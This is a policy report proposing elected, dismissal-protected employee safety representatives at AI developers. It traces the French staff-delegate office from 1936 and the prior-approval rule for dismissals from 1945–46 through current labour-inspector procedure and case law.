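# Elected, dismissal-protected employee safety representatives at AI developers, on the model of the French staff delegates

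## What is proposed, and in what terms?

A safety representative is an employee whom colleagues elect to raise safety matters with the employer. Factories, mines and building sites in many countries have them. The proposal would create this role at AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and would bar them from dismissing a representative without an outside authority's prior approval. It is based on the French staff delegate (*délégué du personnel*), whom workers elected to take their complaints to management.

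Suppose an evaluator at an American AI developer is testing a new model for dangerous abilities. The company plans to release the model on Thursday. On Monday the evaluator concludes that the team has run only a fraction of the planned tests of whether the model can break into computer networks, and that nobody has explained some odd results from the tests it did run. The evaluator tells a manager, who has a deadline and thinks, perhaps rightly, that the worry is overblown. The manager can dismiss the evaluator that afternoon, because American employment is at will by default, meaning either side can end it at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. The evaluator knew this before speaking up, and a colleague who had the same doubts but could lose a work visa might have kept quiet.

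The evaluator's safety concern is a worry that a model, or the way a company builds, tests, secures or releases it, could cause serious harm, including to people outside the company. Safety representatives in a factory mostly protect the people who elected them, so representatives at AI developers would have a broader role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' safety policies, found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three. In most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to release a model. An evaluator who appeals over the manager's head may well be appealing to the person who wants the model released.

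The evaluator is invented, but a recent dispute at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, raises the same difficulty. At the start of October 2026 the company dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They allege that it used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the norms of the time and that their former colleagues now had to guess what was allowed. They asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations and for a public commitment to open debate, but not for elected representatives. If one of them had held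 the proposed office, OpenAI would have had to put its evidence to an outside authority, which might have sided with the company, before the dismissal took effect.

### The three parts

A legislature, or in some cases a company acting alone, could adopt any one part of the proposal without the other two.

The first is an elected office. Employees elect a colleague for a fixed term, and the company must deal with that person on safety matters even if it dislikes the choice. Management cannot fill the post with someone agreeable, but election alone does not stop the company from dismissing the person elected.

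The proposal also includes a secret ballot, so that employees can vote without management or colleagues finding out whom they chose. This matters at a company where people suspect that criticism hurts their chances of promotion, because voting for a known critic is itself a small act of criticism. A show of hands would reveal their votes, as would an online poll that the company's own administrators can read.

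Prior approval is the most distinctly French part of the proposal. It makes a dismissal unlawful unless a public authority has authorised it beforehand. In France that authority is the labour inspectorate, which enforces labour law, and the courts call anyone the rule covers a protected employee. Under more ordinary rules, a company first dismisses the employee, who then has to find a lawyer and prove a bad motive while out of work. Prior approval requires the employer to seek authorisation while the representative is still at work and able to see the test results. A legislature could apply the same rule to unelected safety officers appointed by management.

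France created the office of staff delegate in 1936. Writers often date the general rule requiring prior approval to dismiss a delegate to the same year, but it seems to come from legislation of 1945 and 1946. After a reform in 2017, a single elected body, the social and economic committee, replaced both the staff delegates and the older works committees.

Prior approval would cover only the representative. The evaluator in the example could still lose their job on Monday afternoon. But the evaluator could first have taken their doubts to the representative, who could have raised them with management without naming the evaluator.

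### How the office differs from others like it

Large companies already have people who hear complaints or oversee safety, and several of these roles sound much like a safety representative. The roles differ in who chooses the person and who can remove them. The table gives the usual arrangements, which vary by country and company.

| Role | Who chooses the person | To whom the person answers | What protects the person |
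|---|---|---|---|
| Safety representative, as proposed | Colleagues, by secret ballot | The colleagues who vote | Prior approval of any dismissal |
| Whistleblower | Nobody: the person decides to report | Nobody, within the limits the law sets on reports | Whistleblower protection, usually after the harm |
| Union steward | Union members, or the union's officials | The union and its members | Law against dismissal for union activity, and any contract the union has won |
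| Ombudsman, a neutral official who hears complaints in confidence | The company | Usually the chief executive or the board | The terms of the appointment |
| Company-appointed safety officer | Management | Management | Whatever protects other employees |
| Employee-elected board member | The workforce | The company, to which every director owes legal duties, and the voters at the next election | A director's legal status, plus any special rule on dismissal |

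People are most likely to confuse the representative with the whistleblower. Whistleblower law forbids retaliation, meaning dismissal or other harm for raising a concern, and it covers only certain kinds of report. Lawmakers have to settle which workers it protects, what they may disclose and to whom, as OnLabor's *The fight to protect AI whistleblowers* points out. The remedy also tends to be slow. A bill before the US Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would send complaints to the Department of Labor. According to *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a brief in favour of the bill, a whistleblower could move the case to federal court if the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days. By then the model in the example would have been on sale for months. A representative holds a standing office and can raise a half-formed doubt in a routine meeting, long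 before anyone could say that the company had broken a law.

The ombudsman and the safety officer have the same weakness: the company appoints them and can replace them if they object too often. A safety officer may still know far more than any elected representative and have the authority to halt a test, which the representative might lack.

Employee-elected directors are one form of codetermination, a workforce's right to take part in governing the firm. The other form, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace* defines it, is the works council, a body of elected employees with legal rights in dealing with management. German works councils negotiate agreements on scheduling, performance monitoring and health and safety, among other things, according to Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*. Directors vote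 on strategy, which safety representatives would not do. Directors also meet only occasionally and see only what reaches the board, so they might never hear about an unexplained test result.

### Who has proposed such a thing for AI developers

Nobody appears to have proposed safety representatives at AI developers who are both elected by employees and protected from dismissal. No campaign for the idea exists, and this report examines it as a possible design. Many people have proposed something similar.

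The best-known demand from AI developers' own staff was for more freedom to speak. In June 2024, thirteen people, including current and former employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a public letter calling on companies to lift non-disclosure agreements, which forbid revealing confidential information, and to let workers raise concerns anonymously (Stars and Stripes, 2024). As *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) recounts, news had broken weeks earlier that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign sweeping exit contracts or lose equity they had already earned. Those contracts included a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticising a company even without revealing anything confidential. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

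The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras (2025) argues in *Ethical and Safe AI Development* that freedom to speak is far too little for AI workers. She proposes a second chamber beside the board of directors to represent the workforce. The two chambers would choose top management together, and the workers' chamber could veto the firm's main strategic decisions. She argues that outside regulators learn about AI later than the companies do and will either smother good work or fall under the companies' influence. No fixed list of safety features can settle the matter as seat belts did for cars, because AI's makers keep revising both its aims and its methods. Workers' judgement therefore has to enter each decision as the company makes it. In her view, whistleblower protection fails partly because companies can offset it with generous departure packages tied to non-disclosure agreements. A safety representative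 who could raise a concern but not block a release would presumably also be inadequate in her view.

*Towards a right to shape AI* (2026), by the government-appointed International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, has since proposed something similar for firms of every kind. The paper, which grew out of a report for Spain's labour ministry, would give elected worker representatives a third of board seats in firms with 50 to 1,000 employees and half in larger ones. Works councils would gain a veto over AI systems that a firm introduces into its own workplace, with a paid expert to advise them. Because that veto concerns AI as a tool for managing staff, a dispute at an AI developer over releasing a model to the public would more naturally fall to the board.

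American law gives employees far less representation than this. Two 2018 bills would have reserved between 33% and 40% of large companies' board seats for directors elected by workers, as the Economic Policy Institute notes, but American workers still have no right to elect directors. American Compass' *A proposal for improving labor-management relations in the workplace* argues that Congress would have to amend federal labour law even to allow works councils outside a union.

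Other writers want AI developers to act without waiting for a law. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, by Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein, suggests that the unusual corporate structures of OpenAI and Anthropic could make room for worker-run committees with a say in decisions now left to management. It proposes giving support and quality-assurance staff a voice alongside elite engineers. It also contains the most serious objection to all these ideas, which is that employees do not always have the information they need, and a small elite that stands to become rich from the company's success cannot be counted on to act in the public interest. This objection is strongest against proposals that give employees a vote on strategy and weaker against an office that can only raise concerns, though employees who hold a lot of stock might still prefer a representative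 who rarely raises any.

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, written by a venture capitalist in early 2025, suggests that AI researchers could simply insist on an elected representative on the board and on works councils to advise executives. It argues that they are so few and so hard to replace that they may be the most powerful workforce in modern history. There is some evidence of this leverage. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised, and that pay packages for the most sought-after people are in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone with an offer like that hardly needs protection from dismissal, but the evaluator in the example probably has no such offer. The leverage also may not last. Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its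 peak* warns researchers that if they succeed in automating their own work, their bargaining power will be the first to go. If that is right, staff who want a legally protected office have reason to ask for it soon.

Unions are the route staff have taken in practice. *Unions for AI safety* made the case for a single union across several developers, which could demand a slower pace from all of them at once. A more sceptical essay, *What if AI safety employees unionised*, objects that American unions have a right to bargain over wages, hours and other terms of employment, which may not include safety decisions, and that supervisors generally cannot join. It proposes instead that staff jointly pledge to resign if the company crosses agreed red lines, with a third party counting signatures in confidence. It concedes that signatories would risk millions of dollars in unvested equity, and that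 a company would look for ways to stay technically within the lines. A mass resignation would also leave the company without the people who understood the problem.

The union effort that has gone furthest is at Google DeepMind in Britain, where staff voted in May 2026 to unionise. On November 12 two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that handles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a formal ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a report in WIRED, puts the number of eligible staff at roughly 1,000, while Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), an article sympathetic to the union, puts it at 1,200. The main grievance is military work, and organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. According to Steinhorn, the company's legal position is that staff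 may negotiate over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. A safety representative would face the same argument unless the rules creating the office stated that model safety was part of the job.

The closest match to the elected office itself comes from outside the AI industry's workplaces. New America's *We Need More Worker Voice When Implementing AI* recommends electing "AI monitors" in every workplace that deploys AI. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a group at a company that both builds and uses AI, has demanded working groups of non-managers with a large say in whether and how their parts of the company use AI, and in any layoffs that follow. Both proposals are mainly about AI's effects on the people who have to work with it, whereas the evaluator was concerned about a model the company was about to release to the public.

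## What did France create in 1936, and when did dismissal begin to need approval?

France created staff delegates in June 1936, but the law let employers dismiss them without anyone's approval. In February 1945, France introduced a general rule requiring prior approval to dismiss members of works committees, and it extended the rule to staff delegates in April 1946.

### The strikes and the Matignon agreement

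The strikes began in May 1936 at factories in Le Havre, Toulouse and Courbevoie. *L'action de médiation de l'inspection du travail sous le Front populaire* (de Taillac, 2022), a history published by the French labour ministry, describes how skilled workers there occupied the factories, elected delegates and negotiated collective agreements, often with the town council's support, and how others copied them. Workers were therefore electing delegates before any national text required employers to deal with them. The strikes reached the Paris metal industry on 24 May and then spread across the country, and within a few weeks more than two million people had stopped work. Most employers' organisations had until then refused any contact with the unions.

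Léon Blum, leader of the left-wing Popular Front coalition that had just won the elections, formed a government on 4 June. Three days later he brought the main employers' confederation and the largest union confederation, the CGT, to the Hôtel Matignon in Paris. They agreed that night on wage rises of 7% to 15% and on collective agreements for each industry.

Article 5 of *Les accords de Matignon* (1936) required every establishment with more than ten workers to have at least two delegates, and larger ones to have more. A delegate could take an individual worker's complaint to management if the worker had not been able to settle it directly. The complaint had to concern labour laws and regulations, pay rates, or hygiene and safety. So a machine operator whose foreman ignored a missing guard could ask a delegate to raise it with management, but management could still refuse to fit the guard.

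De Taillac reports that the employers' side asked for the delegates to be elected. Employers who had to deal with somebody probably preferred a member of the workforce to an outside union official.

In article 3 of the agreement, employers promised to disregard union membership when they hired, disciplined or dismissed people, and in article 6 they promised not to punish anyone for the strikes. The first promise resembled a rule that the courts already applied. *Recent Developments of French Labor Law* (Riesenfeld, 1939) cites a 1910 decision in which France's highest civil court treated dismissing someone merely for being a union officer as a civil wrong. Under both the agreement and the court rule, the employer could dismiss first, and the worker then had to show the real reason.

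France already had some elected delegates before 1936. Article 5 made an exception for special cases that the law already covered, and the negotiators probably had the mines in mind. Under a law of 1890, miners elected safety delegates who inspected the underground workings and looked into accidents. Because safety was their whole job, they are a closer precedent for safety representatives at AI developers than the delegates of 1936, who spent much of their time on pay. Armaments factories also had workshop delegates during the First World War, but nobody renewed them afterwards, as de Taillac notes. Some unions had wanted much more. Menu (1965), in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires sociales*, a report to the French Senate, recalls that they drew on English and Russian examples to demand elected delegates who would check whether employers kept to agreed pay and conditions.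 Some union federations wanted delegates to supervise the whole management of the firm, but employers resisted even modest proposals.

### How the law of 24 June 1936 spread the office

The Matignon agreement was between two confederations, and many employers belonged to neither. Seventeen days later, Parliament indirectly gave it legal force. The bill, printed as the Chambre des députés' *Projet de loi modifiant et complétant le chapitre IV bis* (1936), made elected delegates a required clause of a new kind of collective agreement, rather than ordering companies to hold elections.

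A union or an employers' association could ask the labour minister to convene a joint commission for an industry, either in one region or nationally. Its members came from the most representative organisations on each side. If they could not agree, the minister had to mediate when either side asked. Any agreement had to cover a list of subjects, including minimum wages, apprenticeships and, in establishments with more than ten people, delegates whom the staff elected from among themselves. The delegates' powers were much the same as in the Matignon agreement, except that they could now bring a representative of their union.

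The minister could then extend the agreement to every employer in that industry and region, including those who had not signed it. The minister first had to publish a notice and allow at least fifteen days for objections. This law did not require delegates in workplaces that no such agreement covered. Collective agreements nevertheless spread quickly. According to Riesenfeld, only 7.5% of workers had benefited from them in 1933. By the end of May 1937, there were 4,282 agreements covering two million people.

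The bill contained no rule on dismissing delegates. It required each agreement to include clauses on notice periods and on freedom of opinion and union membership, but these protected delegates no more than anyone else. Parliament left negotiators free to add terms more generous than the law, and some agreements evidently did restrict dismissal or rehiring, because arbitrators later ruled on alleged breaches. An industry could have agreed to consult a labour inspector before dismissing a delegate, and some may have done so.

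### What a dismissed delegate could do before the war

Prices rose, wiping out much of the wage increase, and workers began occupying factories again in September. Employers also dismissed delegates. The sociologist Claude Didry described the recognition of delegates in these years as timid and badly shaken by dismissals, at a conference recorded in CHATEFP's *50 ans de dialogue social* (2013).

A law of 31 December 1936 sent such cases to arbitration by requiring the parties to a collective labour dispute to attempt conciliation and then arbitration before any strike or lockout. Each side chose an arbitrator, and a final arbitrator decided if those two disagreed. The law was hastily drafted, and lawyers argued about whether the awards were enforceable. A second law, of 4 March 1938, made awards directly enforceable and led to a Supreme Court of Arbitration, which could overturn them on points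 of law.

This helped some delegates, but arbitrators could hear only collective disputes, and the dismissal of one worker did not normally count as one. According to Riesenfeld, the new court in its first months treated a dismissal as a collective dispute if the employer had dismissed someone because of what they did as a delegate. It was not enough that the dismissed person was a delegate, particularly if the union stayed out of the case. Colleagues could not make the dispute collective by threatening to strike.

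A delegate dismissed the day after complaining about an unsafe machine therefore had a case only if the complaint was the cause. An employer who cited bad timekeeping could dispute the arbitrator's authority to hear the case, and the delegate was already out of the factory. If arbitrators did take the case, they could order reinstatement as well as compensation.

Awards remained difficult to enforce. On 26 October 1938 the Supreme Court of Arbitration refused to let arbitrators write into an award a fine for failing to carry it out. On 12 November the government issued 58 emergency decrees, one of which allowed arbitrators to make a supplementary award fining a party up to 1,000 francs for ignoring the first. As Riesenfeld describes it, this decree strengthened the remedy after a dismissal but did not require approval before one. Another of the 58 decrees may have dealt with delegates more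 directly, in which case an earlier and perhaps narrower rule on their dismissal existed before the war.

Labour inspectors were involved in many disputes of the period, but mainly as mediators. France had only 175 inspectors in 1936, and according to de Taillac, few had an office or a secretary. They spent that summer travelling between strikes and trying to get the two sides to settle. An inspector might well persuade an employer to take back a dismissed delegate, but the law of June 1936 gave inspectors no power to forbid the dismissal.

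### The texts of 1945 and 1946

After France's defeat in 1940, the Vichy government dissolved the union federations. It then issued a Labour Charter, the *Loi du 4 octobre 1941* (1941), built around social committees on which employers and employees sat together. According to a later report of the French Sénat, the Charter left only a single, compulsory union for each group of workers. Employees thus had seats on committees but no independent organisation to back them if they objected. The governments of the Liberation repealed the Charter in 1944, but the works committees they created soon afterwards inherited the social committees' property.

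The idea of the works committee came from the programme of the wartime Resistance, which had called for workers to take part in running the economy. The ordinance of 22 February 1945 set up the committees, and after a 1946 amendment it applied to firms with at least 50 employees. The employer chaired the committee and had a vote, and elected employees held the other votes. Management had to consult the committee about the organisation and general running of the business, and the committee ran or supervised welfare services for staff. The ordinance originally bound members to secrecy about all confidential information, but in 1946 Parliament narrowed this to manufacturing secrets.

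Article 22 required employers to get approval before dismissing a member of the committee. The employer first had to ask the committee to agree. If it did not, the employer could go ahead only if the labour inspector approved. In cases of serious misconduct, the employer could suspend the member at once while waiting for the final decision. This part of article 22 seems to date from the text of February 1945, because Menu's reprint of the ordinance marks later amendments by date and shows none here. The ordinance did not make clear whether a suspended member could go on representing colleagues, and two chambers of France's highest civil and criminal court later gave opposite answers.

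Staff delegates received the same protection fourteen months later. The law of 16 April 1946 confirmed the office under the name *délégué du personnel*, and postwar delegates could present collective complaints as well as individual ones. Article 16 covered their dismissal. During the drafting, the parliamentary committee's spokesman explained that employers sometimes used minor faults as a pretext to get rid of a delegate whom they wrongly saw as a troublemaker. His remark appears in *Colloque juridique sur la réintégration des délégués* (1970), the proceedings of a conference held by the Revue pratique de droit social, a labour law journal close to the CGT.

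In an early case from Nîmes, the owner of a hosiery factory told the local labour inspector on 18 March 1948 that he intended to dismiss two women who were staff delegates. He accused them of disrespect towards management and the forewoman, and of months of manoeuvres that had stirred up disorder, sabotage and open rebellion. Four days later the inspector refused permission because the owner had not supported these claims well enough. The owner then sent documents to the labour minister, who declined to reconsider and said that only the courts could do so.

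The dispute reached the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which ruled on it in 1950 in *Requête du sieur X, tendant à l'annulation pour excès de pouvoir*. The judges upheld the inspector's refusal but annulled the minister's decision, because the minister had the power to review the merits and the owner was entitled to that review. They also explained that the 1946 law was meant to give special protection to delegates whose duties might expose them to arbitrary treatment. When a delegate is accused of stirring up rebellion, it is hard to tell whether the delegate did so or was just doing the job well. Before the war, the owner could have dismissed both women first, and they would have had to contest it afterwards.

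### Why the date matters

The two highest public law courts in France have both treated the protection as a postwar creation. Besides the 1950 ruling, the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2019-787 QPC du 7 juin 2019* (2019) quotes a standard legal reference work as saying that the legislature introduced special protection for staff representatives after the Second World War. In fact, the ordinance on works committees slightly predates the end of the war. The mistaken date of 1936 probably comes from confusing the creation of the office with the creation of its best-known safeguard.

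The office of staff delegate existed for almost ten years before it had its strongest general protection. France is therefore a precedent for AI developers beginning with elections and leaving prior approval for later, but not a very encouraging one, since employers were dismissing delegates within months. It is also not a clean test of an unprotected office, because war and dictatorship took up about half of the period.

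Employers and unions settled the outline of the delegates' office in a single night of bargaining in 1936, under the pressure of mass strikes. Prior approval of dismissals took legislation, because a private agreement cannot by itself give a public inspector the power to make a dismissal unlawful. Legislators acted when employers were politically weak. Menu notes that at some firms the managers had been removed because of their conduct during the German occupation, and temporary committees were running the business. Staff at an AI developer with enough leverage might win an elected representative through negotiation, as French workers did, but they would still need legislation to get the French form of protection, or else a private substitute for the inspector.

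### From two routes to one

The rule of 1945 and 1946 was weaker than today's. A company could dismiss a representative without going to the inspector if the works committee agreed. The committee's members knew the workplace and might recognise a fair dismissal, but they also worked for the employer. Maurice Cohen, editor of the Revue pratique de droit social, warned at the 1970 conference that an employer who dismissed several members and pressured the rest could end up with a committee devoted to management. Such a committee would be unlikely to protect the next critic. Cohen also said that more than half of the establishments that should have had a works committee had none, and there the decision went straight to the inspector.

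In 1959 the government extended the protection to candidates for three months and to people who had left office for six months after their term ended. Without this, an employer could have dismissed a likely winner before the vote, or a troublesome delegate as soon as their term ended. A decree that year required the works committee to hear the employee and then vote on the dismissal by secret ballot.

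The law of 28 October 1982, one of several labour reforms under the minister Jean Auroux, replaced the two routes with a single procedure that required the inspector's prior authorisation, even if the committee agreed to the dismissal. The law also gave representatives a right to reinstatement and compensation if a minister or court later annulled the authorisation. Prior approval in the sense proposed for AI developers has therefore been a uniform rule only since 1982.

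After the 2017 reform, the social and economic committee replaced the staff delegates, the works committees and the separate committees on health, safety and working conditions. Its elected members are protected employees, as are candidates, union delegates and employees who ask the company to hold an election. Under the current labour code, translated in French Business Law's *Article L2314-26 of the French Labour Code*, staff elect the committee's members by secret ballot, either on paper in an envelope or electronically. The 1936 bill required an election but did not mention secrecy. It is less clear when secrecy became compulsory for electing representatives, but by May 1946 the law on works committees required a secret ballot when staff voted to remove a member before the end of a term.

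## How does an employer in France get approval to dismiss a representative?

The employer interviews the representative, usually asks the social and economic committee for an opinion, and then applies to the labour inspector. The inspector hears both sides and has two months to decide. If the inspector does not answer in that time, the silence counts as a refusal. The employer needs approval whatever the reason for the dismissal, including misconduct, redundancy and ill health.

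### Whom the rule covers

Committee members serve four-year terms. The rule protects them and their alternates, who stand in for absent members, during their term and for six months afterwards. The relevant articles of the labour code appear in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2019-787 QPC* (2019), a file of legal texts that the court's staff compiled for a case about a dismissed union delegate. Union delegates, whom a union appoints, keep their protection for twelve months after leaving office if they served for at least a year.

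Candidates are protected for six months from the time they declare their candidacy. An employee who asks the company to hold an election is also protected for six months. Only one person per union and the first person without union backing can claim this second protection, so a whole department cannot gain it by signing the same letter.

An employer who hears that a critic plans to stand for election might try to dismiss them first. The code therefore also protects anyone who can prove that the employer knew of the coming candidacy before calling them to a dismissal interview. Whether someone still has protection also depends on the day the employer sends the invitation to that interview, as Garnier, a legal adviser to the administrative court at Cergy-Pontoise, noted in an opinion on one company's case. The employee's protection in that case ran out, and the company then dismissed him without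 approval. An employer can do the same to any former representative by waiting for the protection to expire.

The approval requirement also covers most other ways an employer might remove a representative. In *Le statut protecteur*, Caseau-Roche and Dorlet, who teach law at the University of Burgundy, explain that an employer cannot impose even a change in working conditions on a representative who objects. The employer must drop the change or ask the labour inspector to approve a dismissal. The inspector must also approve a departure by mutual agreement, and only a clear resignation needs no approval. Under such a rule, an AI developer could not move an evaluator elected as a safety representative from testing models to maintaining the payroll system without the evaluator's consent.

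### From the interview to the decision

The employer must give at least five working days' notice of the interview. In companies with 50 or more employees, the committee then hears the representative and votes on the dismissal by secret ballot. The vote is only advisory, so the employer can apply to the inspector even if every member objects. Candidates for election no longer get this hearing. The Conseil d'État (2025) confirmed in May that the code has not required it since the 2017 reform. The employer still needs the inspector's approval to dismiss them.

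The employer normally has fifteen days after the committee's vote to send the inspector a request with the grounds for dismissal and the minutes of the meeting. During the inquiry, the representative can bring someone from their union. Inspectors also check that the employer followed the earlier steps and can refuse the request if it didn't, according to a ministry reply published by the Assemblée nationale. Inspectors have to give reasons for their decision.

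In the *Guide relatif aux décisions administratives* (2019), Yves Struillou, director of the labour ministry's directorate for labour (DGT), argues for leaving the decision to an administrator because an inspector can investigate while events are still fresh and because the dispute affects the whole workforce as well as the employer and the representative. The rule on silence also helps representatives, since a dismissal cannot go through just because an overworked inspectorate has not opened the file.

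If the employer alleges serious misconduct, it can suspend the representative at once. It must consult the committee within ten days and apply to the inspector within 48 hours of the vote. If the law requires no vote, the employer has eight days from the suspension to apply. If the inspector refuses approval, the suspension and its effects are void. The courts have not always enforced these deadlines strictly. In a 1990 case in the Conseil constitutionnel file, an employer applied seven days after suspending a delegate, although the limit was 48 hours, and the Conseil d'État let the application stand.

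A suspended representative could therefore be away from work for about ten weeks before the inspector has to decide. This would be a serious gap if the rule were copied at AI developers. A company planning to release a model on Thursday could accuse its safety representative of a leak on Monday, suspend them, and release the model before it had to justify the accusation to the outside authority.

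### What the inspector has to decide

The tests go back to two Conseil d'État rulings from 1976 and 1977, as the DGT (2012) reminded inspectors in a circular. The 1976 case, *Safer d'Auvergne*, concerned a staff delegate who headed a local office of a rural land company and had recently left its works committee. The committee had not consented to his dismissal and the inspector refused it, but the agriculture minister, who handled such appeals for farming, approved it in October 1973, and the company dismissed him later that month. The Conseil d'État ruled that his alleged faults were not serious enough and that the minister should not have approved the dismissal.

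The judges also explained how to decide such cases. The dismissal must have no connection with the normal exercise of the representative's mandate (the office and its duties) or with union membership. If the employer alleges misconduct, the inspector must establish the facts and decide whether they are serious enough to justify dismissal, taking into account the employment contract and the demands of the mandate. Even if the inspector finds no fault with the employer's case, the inspector may refuse approval in the public interest, provided the refusal does not excessively harm either side.

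Inspectors sometimes get the facts wrong. In August 1983, seventeen employees of a factory in Sète held its director in his office from one afternoon until the following evening. The inspector refused to approve the dismissal of the five who were protected employees, partly because the employer had not proved what each had done. In 1989 the Conseil d'État found that all five had taken an active part, that the facts were serious enough to justify dismissal, and that confining the director was not part of a representative's normal duties.

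How serious a fault is depends on what led to it. *Conformité à la Constitution du délai dont dispose l'employeur pour notifier le licenciement* (Struillou, 2012) recounts the case of Fabrice Guérineau, a delegate at Humery Frères. In July 2007 he went to the personnel office to ask why €154 was missing from his pay. He spoke aggressively and made a violent gesture that knocked everything off the payroll officer's desk, including a computer screen. An appeal court ruled that this did not justify dismissal, because he and the head of payroll had been in conflict for months and the company's own figures later showed that the July deduction was wrong. The judges were less forgiving of a cook at a young workers' hostel, also a staff delegate, who stole food.

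Representatives can also be disciplined for misjudging what their office allows. In November the Conseil d'État (2025) ruled on a union representative at Maubrac, a company with 48 employees, who had repeatedly left work to carry out his duties. The law gave such representatives paid time off for these duties only in companies with at least 501 employees. Maubrac warned him several times and suspended him for four days, but he left twice more. A lower court had excused him because the ministry's guidance was ambiguous and an inspector had wrongly supported him in writing. The Conseil d'État disagreed because the law was clear and he had ignored the warnings, and it sent the case back for another hearing. A safety representative at an AI developer might make a similar mistake about which test results they may see or discuss, so the rules creating the office would need to specify this precisely.

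The connection with the mandate is often hard to prove, because few employers admit to it. When an employer pleads redundancy, the inspector checks whether the cuts are necessary and whether the company could find the person another post. In *Abellan*, the 1977 case, a company had abolished the job of its head of rentals, who sat on the works committee. It had offered him another post and then withdrawn the offer, though nothing had changed in the meantime. The Conseil d'État took this as a sign that the company wanted him out because of his mandate, and it restored the inspector's refusal. The inspector now has to look for such a connection in every request, whereas before the war a dismissed delegate had to show one just to get an arbitrator to hear the case.

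Public-interest refusals rest mainly on the need to keep the workforce represented or to preserve industrial peace and public order, according to the Conseil constitutionnel. Courts rarely accept the first ground, because alternates or new elections can usually fill the gap. In the Sète case, the inspector had also argued that dismissing all five would cripple the committee just as the factory was about to close. The judges replied that the committee would lose one of its three full members and one of its two alternates, and that the usual rules provided for replacing them. Harm to the employer also limits these refusals. In another case from 1990, a union delegate who managed a food shop had sold large quantities of spirits in breach of tax rules. The Conseil d'État ruled that keeping him on would harm the company too much, even though the inspectors had found a public-interest reason to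 do so.

Neither ground concerns danger to people outside the company. If an AI developer had a sound case for dismissing its safety representative, an inspector applying the French tests would have little basis for refusing just because a dangerous model was nearing release. A legislature that wanted inspectors to be able to refuse for that reason would have to add it as a ground.

### The Nîmes case and the route through the courts

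The hosiery factory in Nîmes had no works committee, so in March 1948 its owner asked the inspector directly for permission to dismiss two delegates. The inspector refused within four days. The owner appealed on 15 May, and on 30 August the labour minister replied that the matter was for the courts.

When the Conseil d'État annulled that reply in 1950, it said that judges could check whether the inspector had acted lawfully and whether the stated reason was factually wrong, but only the minister could decide whether refusing was wise. The owner had therefore lost his only chance of a review on the merits. In *Safer d'Auvergne* (1976), the judges went further and decided for themselves whether the misconduct was serious enough to justify dismissal.

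The minister's mistake was understandable, because the ordinary courts could decide whether an employee's conduct justified ending the contract. The Conseil d'État held that this did not displace the separate power to approve or refuse a dismissal. But employers could still avoid the inspector, because French contract law allowed one party to ask a court to end a contract if the other had not kept to it. An employer could accuse a delegate of breaking the employment contract and ask a civil court to terminate it.

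In the 1974 *Perrier* rulings, France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, barred employers from asking a court to end a representative's contract. It reasoned that the law had given representatives exceptional protection, which employers could not use ordinary contract law to defeat. *Feu la résolution judiciaire du contrat de travail* (Radé, 2001) describes how the court gradually extended this reasoning. In March 2001, the court barred employers from seeking judicial termination for any employee on a permanent contract, except where a statute allowed it, because employers could always use dismissal, which has its own safeguards. Representatives can still ask a court to end the contract if the employer breaks it. If they succeed, the law treats them as unlawfully dismissed.

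The approval rule had existed for almost thirty years before the courts stopped employers from avoiding it in this way. AI developers could avoid a rule that covered only dismissal by other means, for example by letting a fixed-term contract lapse or pressing a representative to sign an exit agreement.

### Appeals and the case of Taoufik B.

Either side can challenge the inspector's decision before the minister or an administrative court. An appeal does not suspend the decision, so the employer can dismiss the representative as soon as the inspector approves, but must keep them in the job on full pay while appealing a refusal.

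Employers find the delays hard to bear. In a written question to the Assemblée nationale, a deputy complained that the minister has four months to answer an appeal and that a court case can follow, so a dispute over an employee who is medically unfit for work can last for years. He put the cost to small and medium-sized companies at up to tens of thousands of euros a month, which seems high for one salary, but some disputes do last for years. Maubrac applied to the inspector in November 2019, and six years later the courts had still not settled whether it could dismiss its representative.

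The greater danger for employees is a quick dismissal after approval, as a case summarised by the Conseil constitutionnel shows. The employer of Taoufik B., an operations manager and union delegate, accused him of using his company car privately. On 1 February 2018, the inspector refused to approve his dismissal. The employer appealed to the minister, whose failure to answer at first counted as a rejection. The minister then withdrew that rejection and approved the dismissal on 8 October.

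A week later, on 15 October, Taoufik B. asked the administrative court to annul the approval. Because that could take a long time, he also asked an emergency judge to suspend it in the meantime. An emergency judge can do so if the matter is urgent and there is serious doubt about whether the decision is lawful. On 16 October the employer notified him of his dismissal. On 9 November the judge rejected the request without considering whether the approval was lawful, because the employer had already used it to dismiss him and there was nothing left to suspend.

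This followed from settled case law. Since 1977 the Conseil d'État had treated an approval as used up once the employer dismissed the person, and since 2005 the Cour de cassation had held that a dismissal takes effect when the employer sends the letter. An employer who learns of a request for suspension can therefore defeat it by sending the dismissal letter. Taoufik B. also could not turn to the employment tribunal, which has to wait until the administrative courts have ruled on the approval. He argued that this left him worse off than an ordinary employee, who can ask that tribunal for an emergency order.

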